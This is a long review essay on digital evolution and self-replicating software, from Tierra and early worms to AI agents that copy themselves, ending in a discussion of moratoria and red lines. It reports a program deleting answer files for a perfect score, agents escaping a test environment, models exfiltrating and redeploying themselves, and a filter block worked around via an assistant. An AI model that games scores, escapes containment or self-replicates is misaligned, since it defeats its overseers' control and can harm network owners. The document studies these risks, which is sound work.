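Some larger models could do what Qwen3-0.6B could not, which was write a description that could reproduce itself. When Hintze tested a range of models, five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven mid-sized models that anyone can download, but none of the 18 smaller models did. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, working as Hintze's assistant, wrote the descriptions for the main experiments and ran those experiments, but its provider's filter blocked the request when Hintze asked it directly for a description.

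The results weaken the fear that today's chatbots are about to start evolving by themselves, because the models that can write a replicator are too large to reproduce easily by teaching. They strengthen the fear that someone will breed tiny models for a narrow and harmful job, which Hintze thinks is already possible. Hintze did not test whether a capable model might copy itself exactly and then continue training the copy. The successes with tiny models also came from only one population and a few single lineages, so they show that such results are possible but not how often they occur.

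In a closing note, Hintze asks any AI that reads or learns from the paper not to make itself evolve, because replicators that evolve become a species of their own, and species compete for resources. Hintze also appeals to the AI's own interest, arguing that after enough generations its descendants "would no longer be you".

The experiments partly support this, since the story and the facts decayed once nothing protected them. The request could work as a safeguard only before evolution began, on a system that could choose and was moved by reasons. Among systems that were already evolving, those that ignored the request would leave more descendants than those that obeyed it.

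### Useful products and lasting novelty

Digital evolution has produced real but narrow results. Tierra's organisms became almost six times as efficient at copying themselves, and one used a programming trick that experts also use, but in a tangled form that no expert would write. Hintze's lineage mastered its game no faster than an ordinary search without a language model. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved table that people used for nearly two decades, but the system that produced it bred designs that did not copy themselves.

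Ray hoped that digital evolution would produce intelligence. *TIERRA*, an outline of his project, gives as one reason that only evolution had a proven ability to do so. That reason is much weaker now that engineers have built very capable AI by training models.

None of these experiments has matched the sustained novelty of natural evolution. Evolution in Tierra levelled off, and Hintze's parameter-copying populations stalled, froze or died. The programs in Cicala and colleagues' system reached a limit, partly because they had only 32 bytes to work with and could not solve a problem together. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw several waves of replicators, but say that how much complexity can arise is still an open question.

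Novelty is also hard to measure. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, a later study using Avida, notes that there is no objective way to measure the complexity of an organism's traits. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used a score based on how far a computer can compress the contents of memory. The score is near zero for random text and high for a memory filled with copies of one program. A rising score can therefore mean that a single replicator has taken over and nothing new has followed.

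These failures weaken the expectation that digital life will soon diversify as animals did in the Cambrian, but they don't show that it never could. Natural evolution had a planet and billions of years, and most of these programs would fit in a line or two of print. The ceiling disappoints enthusiasts, and for the same reason it is reassuring to people worried about suffering or loss of control.

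### What a sealed machine leaves out

Results from a sealed system can depend heavily on when the experimenter stops. If Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had ended every run after 128 rounds, they would have seen replicators take over in 3 of 1,000 runs and might have called them a curiosity. After 16,000 rounds, replicators had taken over in 400. On an open network, there would be no set limit on how long replicators had to emerge.

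The Google experiments also let a program read and overwrite any partner it meets. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that many real systems restrict such access, and they don't know how far their results would hold on those systems. Passwords and permissions would make copying harder on a network, but a program that got past them would find far more computing power and many more kinds of program to exploit.

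Behaviour that evolved in confinement may also fail outside it. Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit that told two signals apart perfectly, but Lehman and colleagues report that it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on quirks of the chip on which it had evolved. An organism might likewise be more or less dangerous on a network than it was in a sealed system.

A sealed experiment also cannot easily show whether organisms would evolve to escape. Tierra's organisms could not run outside their virtual computer, so a mutation that carried one out would have brought it no offspring, and selection could not have favored it. Even a perfect record would show only that Ray's barrier was well designed, not that evolving programs are poor at crossing barriers when something on the other side would help them multiply. By contrast, the program that deleted the answer files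 had access to files beyond its own code, and using that access gave it a perfect score.

People are the hardest thing to include in these experiments. On a network, some machine owners would delete the organisms, some would ignore them, and others might find them useful and spread them. Researchers can simulate the owners, but simulated owners do only what the researchers thought of. Ray's networked version of Tierra instead used real machines with real owners.

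## Replicators outside the laboratory

Programs were copying themselves across shared networks before Ray tried it. Most were worms, which pass from one computer to another without anyone's help.

### Worms

John Shoch and Jon Hupp, of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, built some of the earliest worms to put idle office computers to work, much as Ray later hoped to do. In a 1982 article, they described leaving a small worm running overnight and finding about 100 crashed machines the next morning. They suspected that the program had become corrupted as it moved between computers. Each machine that loaded the damaged version crashed, and the worm then looked for another. Shoch and Hupp stopped it with an emergency signal they had built in to halt every worm on the network.

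If they were right about the cause, a single copying error did all this damage without giving the worm any advantage. A mutation can be harmful even if natural selection doesn't favour it.

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet, apparently to show how weak its security was. The worm deleted no files. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris feared that administrators would make their machines falsely answer yes, so he had the worm ignore that answer one time in seven. This was far too often, and copies piled up until many machines could do little but run them.

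Morris's friend Paul Graham later recalled that the commonly cited figure of 6,000 computers infected by the Morris worm came from two guesses: that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected one in ten. The US General Accounting Office estimated that the worm cost between $100,000 and $10 million.

Morris asked a friend to send out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late to help. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the worm's code and sent out fixes within about a day. Administrators disconnected their machines, closed the security holes and restarted. Most of the network recovered within days. The US government then funded a permanent emergency team to respond to such attacks, and a court sentenced Morris to probation, community service and a fine.

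The recovery was quick partly because every copy was the same program, so one repair stopped them all. Worms stay the same because networks check data for errors and resend anything damaged, and because a random change to ordinary machine code usually breaks it. Some viruses scramble their code to hide from antivirus software, but they carry out the same instructions once unscrambled.

New kinds of computer worm appear when people write them. The writers borrow tricks from worms that spread well, so malicious software changes over time as tools do. The theoretical biologist who blogs as alexwasburne uses the example of stone blades, which led to spears, scalpels and butter knives because people kept copying and altering them.

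Even a computer worm that doesn't change can be hard to eliminate. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, although Microsoft had released a patch the month before. More than six years later, hundreds of thousands of machines were still infected because their owners had never installed the patch or removed the worm.

### Network Tierra as it ran

Unlike the worms, the programs in Ray's network experiment could evolve. According to Elon University's summary of a 1995 *Wired* article, Ray was confident that simple organisms would respond to the size and instability of the internet by becoming multicellular. DigitalSpace's *Digital Burgess Conference Follow-up* reports that he proposed setting aside ten per cent of cyberspace as a nature reserve at a 1997 conference in the Canadian Rockies.

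Ray and Hart (1999), in *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*, started with an organism of ten "cells". Each cell was a thread, one of several sequences of instructions that a program carries out at the same time, and cells that executed the same instructions belonged to the same type. Two of the cells copied the genome, each doing half. The other eight each gathered information about a different machine, and together they determined where an offspring would find the best conditions.

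The organism therefore began with two cell types. The researchers hoped that evolution would produce three or more, and it produced three. In *Evolution of Complexity*, Ray explains that the eight sensory cells split into two groups, which divided the work that all eight had done before. He called this the first sign that a network could cause the kind of increase in complexity that led to the Cambrian explosion.

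The increase was real by the measure Ray had chosen. But the new cell type took over part of an existing job, whereas the Cambrian, by DigitalSpace's account, produced 10,000 new species. Ray wrote that digital evolution had "a very limited record of accomplishments". No evolved organism had held more than several thousand bits of genetic information, about as much as a paragraph or two of text.

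The practical results were also small. In *Revolution in A-Life Evolution*, Slack (1994) reported that anyone would be free to breed products from the organisms, but Ray describes none in his later account. British Telecom, which hoped to evolve its future software, had tried Tierra and found it excellent at producing diverse, small, useful programs. But the company wanted ten million lines of code, and nothing it tested came close to that.

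The experiment was also much smaller than the reserve Ray had proposed, for which he had hoped to get thousands of machines. He doesn't say in his account of the results how many took part, though there must have been more than eight, because an organism compared eight and then moved on to another group. A larger network might have produced more, so the disappointing result is harder to interpret.

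Network Tierra shows that people can take part in such an experiment without giving up control of their computers. Owners chose whether to install the software, and the organisms could use one block of a machine's memory but not its disk. Ray said that if an owner stopped the program, the organisms would experience this as a "local catastrophe".

### Agents that have to earn their keep

More recent projects have used money as the resource that digital organisms compete for. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a self-copying program that ran in 2022 on a test version of Ethereum, a network for cryptocurrency and for programs that handle it. The aim was to make artificial agents that live for themselves rather than as tools. The paper reports that the system worked, but coins on a test network have no real value, so the trial couldn't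 show whether such a program would earn enough to keep running.

Developers working with the computing company Phala tried this with real money in Spore.fun, which they launched on 25 December 2024. In *Spore in the Wild* (2025), Hu and Rong studied it by collecting 17,214 social media posts from the original agent, tracing transactions and interviewing the developers.

Each agent was a program built around a language model, with its own memory, digital wallet and account on the social network X. The agent issued a meme coin, a cryptocurrency token that people buy mainly because they expect others to buy it. An agent could reproduce if the market value of its coins reached $500,000. If it did not reach that target within a set period, such as 14 days, it had to destroy itself. Offspring inherited their parent's settings, such as how often to post, with random changes.

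Hu and Rong report the number of agents born in each generation. Dividing each generation's count by the previous generation's gives the average number of offspring per agent, a rough measure of fitness.

| Generation | Agents | Offspring | Average per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A population dies out if this average stays below one. By 18 May 2025, all 13 descendants were dead and only the original agent was still running. It held coins worth $1.1 million.

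The agents copied themselves, varied and faced selection, so Spore.fun met the conditions for evolution. But 13 births are far too few to show that selection improved anything. The market seems to have mattered more than the agents' inherited settings. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that money poured into the coins of the first two offspring, Adam and Eve, almost as soon as they appeared.

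Automated traders known as snipers bought up new coins the moment agents issued them, which left little money for the new agents. Hu and Rong call what followed an evolutionary arms race, but the developers, rather than the agents, adapted by writing defences against the snipers.

The agents Adam and Eve had identical code, but within two weeks they were posting opposite views on whether people should help design their offspring. Hu and Rong attribute this to the agents' different memories rather than to any intention. Memory also made the agents easy to manipulate. Hecklers could make one repeat an insult by sending it the same phrase many times.

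Phala said in its promotional material that the agents evolve "without human intervention" and that this would help create artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The study contradicts the first claim, since developers rescued the agents from snipers and could shut any of them down. It also does not support the claim about intelligence, since every agent used the same language model and reproduction changed only the settings around it. Hu and Rong conclude that the project did not achieve open-ended evolution.

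Some traders gained from Spore.fun, and others probably lost. The agents were easy to stop because they depended on buyers, X and the developers' goodwill, but shutting them down would not have returned anyone's money. They also ran on hardware that prevents even its owner from seeing or altering what a program is doing, which would make a harmful agent harder to investigate.

#### Living on a budget

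*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) focused on survival rather than reproduction. The researchers ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. They built the agents on OpenClaw, an existing agent platform, but removed its instruction against self-preservation. Each call to its language model used up part of an agent's budget, and an agent that ran out counted as dead.

One early agent woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget waking up at night only to go back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval. The agent then named itself sami and rewrote its self-description as a greeting to "the next self who wakes up".

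The agents found it hard to make money. People ignored their mass posting and at one point dismissed it as "slop". A map of sami's memory after ten weeks includes a cluster that a language model labelled "Monetization Dead Ends". Masumori and colleagues report a first income from outside the project, but one payment doesn't show that an agent can cover its costs. They also created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and added tools that the agents requested. The researchers don't claim to have created artificial life, and they are cautious about releasing their full code because others might misuse it.

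*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that the technology already exists for an agent to earn money, rent computers and start copies of itself. But Spore.fun and OpenLife suggest that the hard part may be finding people who will keep paying.

### AI systems that copy themselves

The agents in Spore.fun and OpenLife relied on language models but could reproduce without copying the models. Other researchers have tested whether a model can copy its own parameters to another computer and start running there.

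In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China told two models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to copy themselves. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine of ten. The researchers had given the models the tools they needed, so the trials didn't show whether a model could find money and a computer by itself.

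*RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers more of the process by testing four abilities: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's parameters, setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping that copy running. They found that the models of the time were not a credible threat but were improving quickly.

According to AISI, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This is a lenient standard. A model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time passes it, because

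1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52.

To copy itself in the real world, a model would have to complete many steps in a row. If it had a 90 per cent chance of completing each of ten steps, it would complete them all only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). The models also never passed the identity checks that banks use, so they would probably have needed human help to open an account.

By May 2026, some AI models could break into other computers on a test network and copy themselves there. Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, had instructed them to do so, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus models succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time in some scenarios. But Palisade had planted the weaknesses that the models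 exploited. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly told The Guardian that a well-monitored company would probably notice 100 gigabytes moving across its network for every new copy.

A smaller model would be easier to hide. Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) on 12 October 2026. The paper suggests that small models may be months away from being able to spread across cheap household devices such as television boxes. Such a population might take days to double, but it would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the steps separately, but made mistakes when combining them. Larger models could complete a simplified version of the whole process. Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would catch up by the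 end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains how simplified the test was. GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, spread a working AI system to all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, and to seven in the other. But the devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it ran elsewhere and installed a much smaller model on each device rather than a copy of itself.

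Cheap hardware is also very slow. Fifteen television boxes working together ran a mid-sized model at 0.39 tokens a second, taking more than four minutes to write 100 words. Slow copying would give defenders time. If a population doubled every three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month and a million in two, so defenders who acted in the first month would have few copies to find.

#### When copying could become evolution

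A model that copies its parameters exactly isn't evolving, but its copies might also pass on something that varies, such as notes about what worked. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that a small model in Anthropic's tests read notes left by its predecessors, and its success rate rose from 45 per cent to 84 per cent by the fifth generation.

This is the inheritance of acquired improvements that Farmer and Belin predicted in 1990. It isn't yet natural selection, because copies that inherit better notes do better but don't make more copies, just as a student who inherits good lecture notes does better without having more children. If copies with better notes did make more copies, the notes would evolve even though the parameters stayed the same.

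AI agents have also shared notes outside a replication test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, leaving notes for one another. OpenAI had started these agents itself, so they shared what they learned without reproducing.

An agent might not need to copy any model parameters to replicate. The essay *Personality self-replicators* points out that agents like those on OpenClaw consist of a few small text files plus access to a language model that someone else runs. Text files are far easier to copy than a large model, and easier to change without breaking. The essay warns that such agents could cause harm much as computer viruses do and be as hard to shut down, and that evolution could then make the problem worse. However, a company running the language model could cut them off, which it couldn't do to a worm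 carrying its own model. The essay doesn't report that such agents have spread.

### Scenarios of digital proto-life

In a 2026 article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, Ulrich, of the University of Pennsylvania, argues that existing software already has what it needs to evolve. Cloud computing, shared code and cryptocurrency provide replication, variation and differences in success. He explores where this could lead in three invented stories about what he calls digital proto-life:

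- In "Lamarck", programs that write code modify themselves.
- In "Remora", companion chatbots seek resources from people who have become attached to them.
- In "Mycelium", trading programs operate through legally registered companies.

Ulrich uses these stories to show how software might acquire computing budgets, emotional influence and legal power without being generally intelligent. They suggest what to watch for, but they are not evidence that any of it is happening. Spore.fun is the closest real case to Mycelium, and its agents left too few offspring to sustain their population.

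Ulrich suggests limiting how fast software may replicate, which would make such comparisons routine. The limits would be modelled on the number epidemiologists use for how many people each infected person infects. The averages in the Spore.fun table are a crude version of this number. Regulators would have to keep measuring it, since it rose from 2 to 3 and then fell to 0.25 within a few months. A population that looks harmless in a weak market might grow again in a strong one.

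### What so few cases can support

The Xerox worm shows that a replicator can do widespread damage without malice, intelligence or evolution, and Network Tierra shows that a network alone doesn't guarantee a burst of new forms.

The Ethereum trial, Network Tierra and Spore.fun all aimed at evolution on a network, and none caused a disaster, but three safe runs are too few to rule out even quite a high risk. If each had had a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster, all three would still have avoided one about 6 per cent of the time (0.4³ = 0.064). It would take about 300 safe runs to be reasonably confident that the chance was below 1 per cent, and those runs would have to resemble whatever people planned to release next.

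The known cases are not a fair sample. People know about them because the makers published their results or because computers crashed. A replicator that spread slowly and used little of each computer's capacity might leave no record, so the lack of known cases of this kind is only weak evidence that there are none.

These programs were also easier to stop because their copies shared a weakness. Every Xerox worm responded to the same signal, every copy of Morris's worm needed the same security holes, and every Spore.fun agent needed buyers. Evolution could remove such weaknesses, since a variant without one would survive when the others died. None of these populations evolved long enough to test this.

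## Whether restraint is possible: inevitability, past moratoria and public opinion

Some people who fear digital organisms still want to build them, because they expect someone to do it anyway and would rather careful people did it first. Langton counted inevitability among his reasons for studying artificial life, and Farmer and Belin expected a new class of organisms by 2090 at the latest. In a modest sense digital organisms already exist, since programs that copy themselves and evolve have been around for decades. It is still unclear whether anyone will release ones that can live and compete on open networks.

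### Whether it will happen anyway

The case for building digital organisms first combines three claims: that they will exist eventually, that they will exist soon whatever anyone does, and that careful people will improve the outcome by taking part. Its supporters usually argue for the first claim and then treat the other two as proved.

Suppose that each year there is a 5 per cent chance that someone releases such an organism. A release is then as likely as not within 14 years, and almost certain eventually. If people could cut the yearly chance to 1 per cent, a release would still be almost certain eventually, but it would take 69 years to become as likely as not. The chance of a release within 30 years would fall from 79 per cent to 26 per cent. A release is "inevitable" in both cases, yet anyone alive today would have good reason to prefer one to the other. The extra decades would give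 engineers time to learn how to detect and contain evolving programs, but would also postpone any benefits.

The yearly chance need not stay the same, either. It could rise as computers get cheaper, or fall as networks become harder to enter.

Taking part improves the outcome only if the careful group finishes before the careless ones and if finishing first helps. Finishing first may not help much with replicators, because one organism on a network doesn't keep another out. In August 2003, someone released Welchia, a worm that entered Windows computers through the same security hole as the harmful Blaster worm, removed Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. But Welchia produced so much traffic searching for more machines that it disrupted networks itself.

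A careful group could still learn things that help defenders. But it can learn many of them in a sealed machine, so this is a reason for contained research, not for a release.

Racing can also bring the danger closer. In 1939, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), this set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

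### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues ask what happens when many groups can each take a step that affects everyone. Suppose that 20 groups could release a digital organism and that each has an independent 5 per cent chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Each group is very likely to hold back, but it is still more likely than not that at least one will go ahead with a release. To bring the overall chance of a release down to 10 per cent, each group's chance of going ahead would have to be about 0.5 per cent.

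The groups don't have to be selfish or reckless. In the model Bostrom and colleagues use, every group wants what is best for everyone and honestly estimates the step's value, but the estimates contain random errors. If the step is harmful, the group that most overestimates its value will take it, however many others have judged it correctly. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

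If a step has a true value of −1 and estimates typically miss by about 1 in either direction, a single group will wrongly think the step worthwhile about 16 per cent of the time. With four groups, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about half, and with five it is 58 per cent. If the five groups vote and abide by the majority, the chance of a wrong decision falls to about 3 per cent.

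One of their examples is a real replicator, the rabbit. In 1859, Australia had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have imported them. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, brought in a dozen or two for hunting and reportedly said that "a few rabbits could do little harm". The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The calculation with 20 groups also shows what each kind of restraint can achieve.

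| What the 20 groups do | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|
| All decide alone | 64% |
| One rules it out, 19 decide alone | 62% |
| 18 keep to a shared ban, two decide alone | 10% |
| One goes ahead because "someone will anyway" | 100% |

A group that acts on the inevitability argument raises the chance that digital life is created from 62 per cent to 100 per cent. The argument is tempting because one group holding back alone hardly changes the odds. A shared rule lowers them far more, even when two groups refuse to join.

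The figures assume that the groups decide independently. Groups that read the same papers and talk to one another will tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance of at least one release would be lower than 64 per cent, though a vote would also protect less against a mistaken release. The curse does harm only if releasing digital organisms would be bad, and it helps if releasing them would be good, because only one group has to recognise this.

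Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Groups can share their evidence before deciding. A group that can't do this can allow for the curse by asking what it should believe if it were the only one in favour. In a version of the model where good and bad steps are equally common, each of four groups should act only if it estimates the value to be above 1, instead of above 0. Groups can also agree to follow a vote, a law or an existing institution even when they think it is mistaken, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought."

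Requiring every country to approve a project can also go wrong, because the most pessimistic country would decide and the world would lose some good projects. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, so a majority rule is usually better than one that gives everyone a veto.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a serious objection to their own advice: many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that some defiance may have been needed in the past to offset a strong pressure to conform. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on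 an online forum, builds on this objection.

Thomas Ray was a maverick of this kind. Experts told him that his programs would never evolve, and he was right to ignore them. But the curse applies to actions that significantly affect others, and Tierra ran on a virtual computer, so Ray could be wrong without harming anyone else. The case for deferring to others starts when an organism could reach their machines or might be able to suffer.

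### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists faced a similar choice in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the alarm over this work to a course at Cold Spring Harbor in the summer of 1971. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told the class that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The instructor, Robert Pollack, was appalled and called Berg to try to stop the work. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz became uneasy and dropped the experiment.

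In July 1974, a committee that Berg chaired called publicly for a pause on certain experiments. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, this was the first time scientists in any discipline had adopted a voluntary moratorium in a new field. In February 1975, more than 140 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next.

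Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) ended most of the pause on recombinant DNA research with *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They admitted that estimates of the danger would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and proposed matching the strength of containment to the estimated risk. At the lowest of four levels, scientists would wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. At the highest, they would work behind air locks, shower on leaving and incinerate the exhaust air from their safety cabinets. Because air locks can fail, riskier experiments would also need bacteria that could barely multiply outside the laboratory.

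Berg and colleagues still wanted scientists to defer experiments with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with genes for toxins, and to avoid growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make harmful products. They expected to revise the rules as they learned more.

The US National Institutes of Health turned the principles into guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them in steps. The Congressional Research Service (1982) records that about four-fifths of all studies used one weakened strain of *E. coli*. In 1980 officials stopped requiring many scientists using it to report the details of their experiments, then lowered the physical requirements. In July 1981 the institutes' advisory committee voted to exempt work with the strain altogether. The episode probably delayed research by at most two or three years.

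Asilomar therefore disproves the claim that scientists can never hold back from something they are able to do, but it doesn't show that they will give up something they badly want, because the rules gave them a way to get on with the research. Alexander Capron, who attended, recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that worries about danger prompted the meeting, but that most participants were excited about continuing their work.

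The arrangement came under commercial pressure almost at once. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, while the pause was in force. Yi notes that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, breached the guidelines a few years later in the race to clone the insulin gene.

Historians still disagree about the Asilomar meeting. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that the historian of science Luis Campos described three rival accounts at a fiftieth-anniversary gathering. Some people remember Asilomar as a model of responsibility, others as a needless disruption of science, and others as a manoeuvre by an elite to escape regulation. The first and last accounts can both be true, because scientists had sincere fears and also had an interest in writing the rules before politicians did.

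### Mirror life

The biologists who now oppose mirror life want to stop it before anyone can make it. Life on Earth uses molecules of one handedness, and a mirror bacterium would be made of their mirror images. Some researchers had hoped to build one. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants in 2019, worth nearly $4 million in all, for work towards mirror cells that people could "safely deploy".

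In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) in *Science*, alongside a 299-page technical report. One of them was Richard Lenski, who had led the Avida study of complex features. The group warned against creating mirror life because they feared that immune systems would fail to recognise mirror bacteria and that viruses and predators could not attack them. The bacteria could then infect people, animals and plants and spread without the usual checks.

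Several of the group had changed their minds. Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had worked towards mirror cells. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, she said that the practical uses that had attracted her and others to the field now terrified them. A bacterium that no virus can infect would be useful in a factory, but the same resistance would make it dangerous if it escaped. Many of the group had also assumed that mirror bacteria would starve outside the laboratory, until they worked out that nature contains enough food the bacteria could use.

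The group recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in controls, unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This recommendation is much stricter than the one made at Asilomar, where scientists trusted containment for most experiments.

Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms at the University of Texas, thinks that mirror bacteria would compete badly and soon die out. He told Scientific American that the warning was like banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime thirty years later. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* points out that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report. Nobody can settle the matter by experiment without making the organism. But the argument for restraint doesn't depend on certainty about the danger, because the benefits are small. WHO's *Questions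 and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) lists few beyond scientific curiosity and says that chemists could probably make enough useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria.

Governments and international bodies responded to the warning over the next two years. The UK government's *Mirror life* (2025) reports that experts at a government roundtable in January 2025 wanted regulators to distinguish mirror molecules from anything that can replicate. In *Mirror Life*, published in March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to define red lines before the organisms become feasible. UNESCO's bioethics committee asked for a worldwide moratorium.

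On 20 July 2026, the United States stopped funding any attempt to create mirror organisms. The ban appears in a footnote to the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which classes such attempts with dangerous changes to viruses and bacteria. The ban covers only federally funded work, and U.S. officials noted that stopping privately funded work would take further legislation.

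No binding global ban on mirror life exists, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by scientists at the National University of Singapore who had co-hosted a meeting on the subject in September 2026. They also describe a dispute over how early to stop the research, because the same techniques lead to useful drugs and to mirror cells. Some scientists would prohibit the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that makes proteins. Others would monitor the work more closely as it approaches a cell that copies itself.

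Restraint seems to be holding so far. Members of the 2024 group do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. But restraint is easy while nobody knows how to make them, and most experts think that is at least a decade away. It will be harder if the work becomes cheap. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* says some scientists may try anyway, because they reject the warnings or think they can control the risk. RAND's researchers advise against secrecy, which they think would be impossible to keep and would make rivals suspicious. They want the United States to work openly with China.

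### How well these cases fit software

Digital organisms differ from both in ways that make restraint harder in some places and easier in others.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Mirror bacteria, 2026 | Digital organisms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make them | Specialist laboratories | Nobody yet | Anyone with a computer, if the organisms are simple |
| What funders control | Most of the work | Publicly funded work | Little, since simple experiments cost almost nothing |
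| How the means spread | Through trained people and materials | Through trained people and materials | By download |
| Sealed experiments | Accepted, with graded containment | Opposed, even with built-in controls | Common since 1990 |

Low costs make the curse worse because more groups can afford to act. If 1,000 people could each release an organism, and each had a one in a thousand chance of doing so, the chance of at least one release would be 63 per cent, about the same as with the 20 groups. Cutting off grants would not stop someone working at home. Hintze's experiment with a small language model and its child cost no more than 200 dollars in rented computing.

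An organism is easier to monitor when it needs a lot of hardware or depends on a company's language model. Small programs have few such points of control, and capable models may soon have fewer too if Zhou and Freeman are right about household devices.

Software, however, is easier to contain than microbes. *Trust in Science*, a study of moratoria on genetic research, explains that biologists could not easily study recombinant DNA without exposing people to it, because microbes are hard to handle and multiply once they escape. Philippe Kourilsky, who attended Asilomar, asked how anyone could find out the real danger without taking some risk. A programmer can come much closer to studying the danger safely. Tierra's organisms could run only on its virtual computer, a safeguard comparable to the weakened bacteria that biologists used.

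Researchers could adapt Asilomar's scale to digital organisms. Programs confined to a virtual computer might need only ordinary care, while programs that evolve in a real machine's language would need a computer with no network connection. Organisms that must use a network could run on one that nobody else depends on. Releases onto the open internet would go on the list of deferred experiments. A cap on population size could replace the ten-litre limit. Such a scale would let most of the science continue, which gives researchers a reason to keep to it.

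Mirror life is a poor model for sealed digital experiments, because one escaped mirror bacterium might be enough to start an uncontrollable spread, whereas one escaped Tierra program would do nothing. It is a better model for releasing capable digital organisms, because in both cases people would find out whether they could recall the organism only after they needed to.

A rule can be worth having even if someone eventually breaks it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compares mirror life with nuclear weapons and concludes that treaties limited the spread of those weapons but didn't entirely prevent it. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that, against a broad consensus among scientists, he had edited the genes of human embryos that became twin girls. A court sent him to prison. Unlike these breaches, a released digital organism makes copies of itself, so restraint that works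 nearly all the time is less valuable for digital organisms than it has been for nuclear weapons.

### Rules that already apply

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations, asking governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. The organisers gave unauthorised self-replication as an example of what to prohibit. Both documents are requests with no legal force. Because they concern AI systems, they would cover an evolving language model but perhaps not a Tierra program. Müller and colleagues' demand for central control of AI reproduction goes further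 than either.

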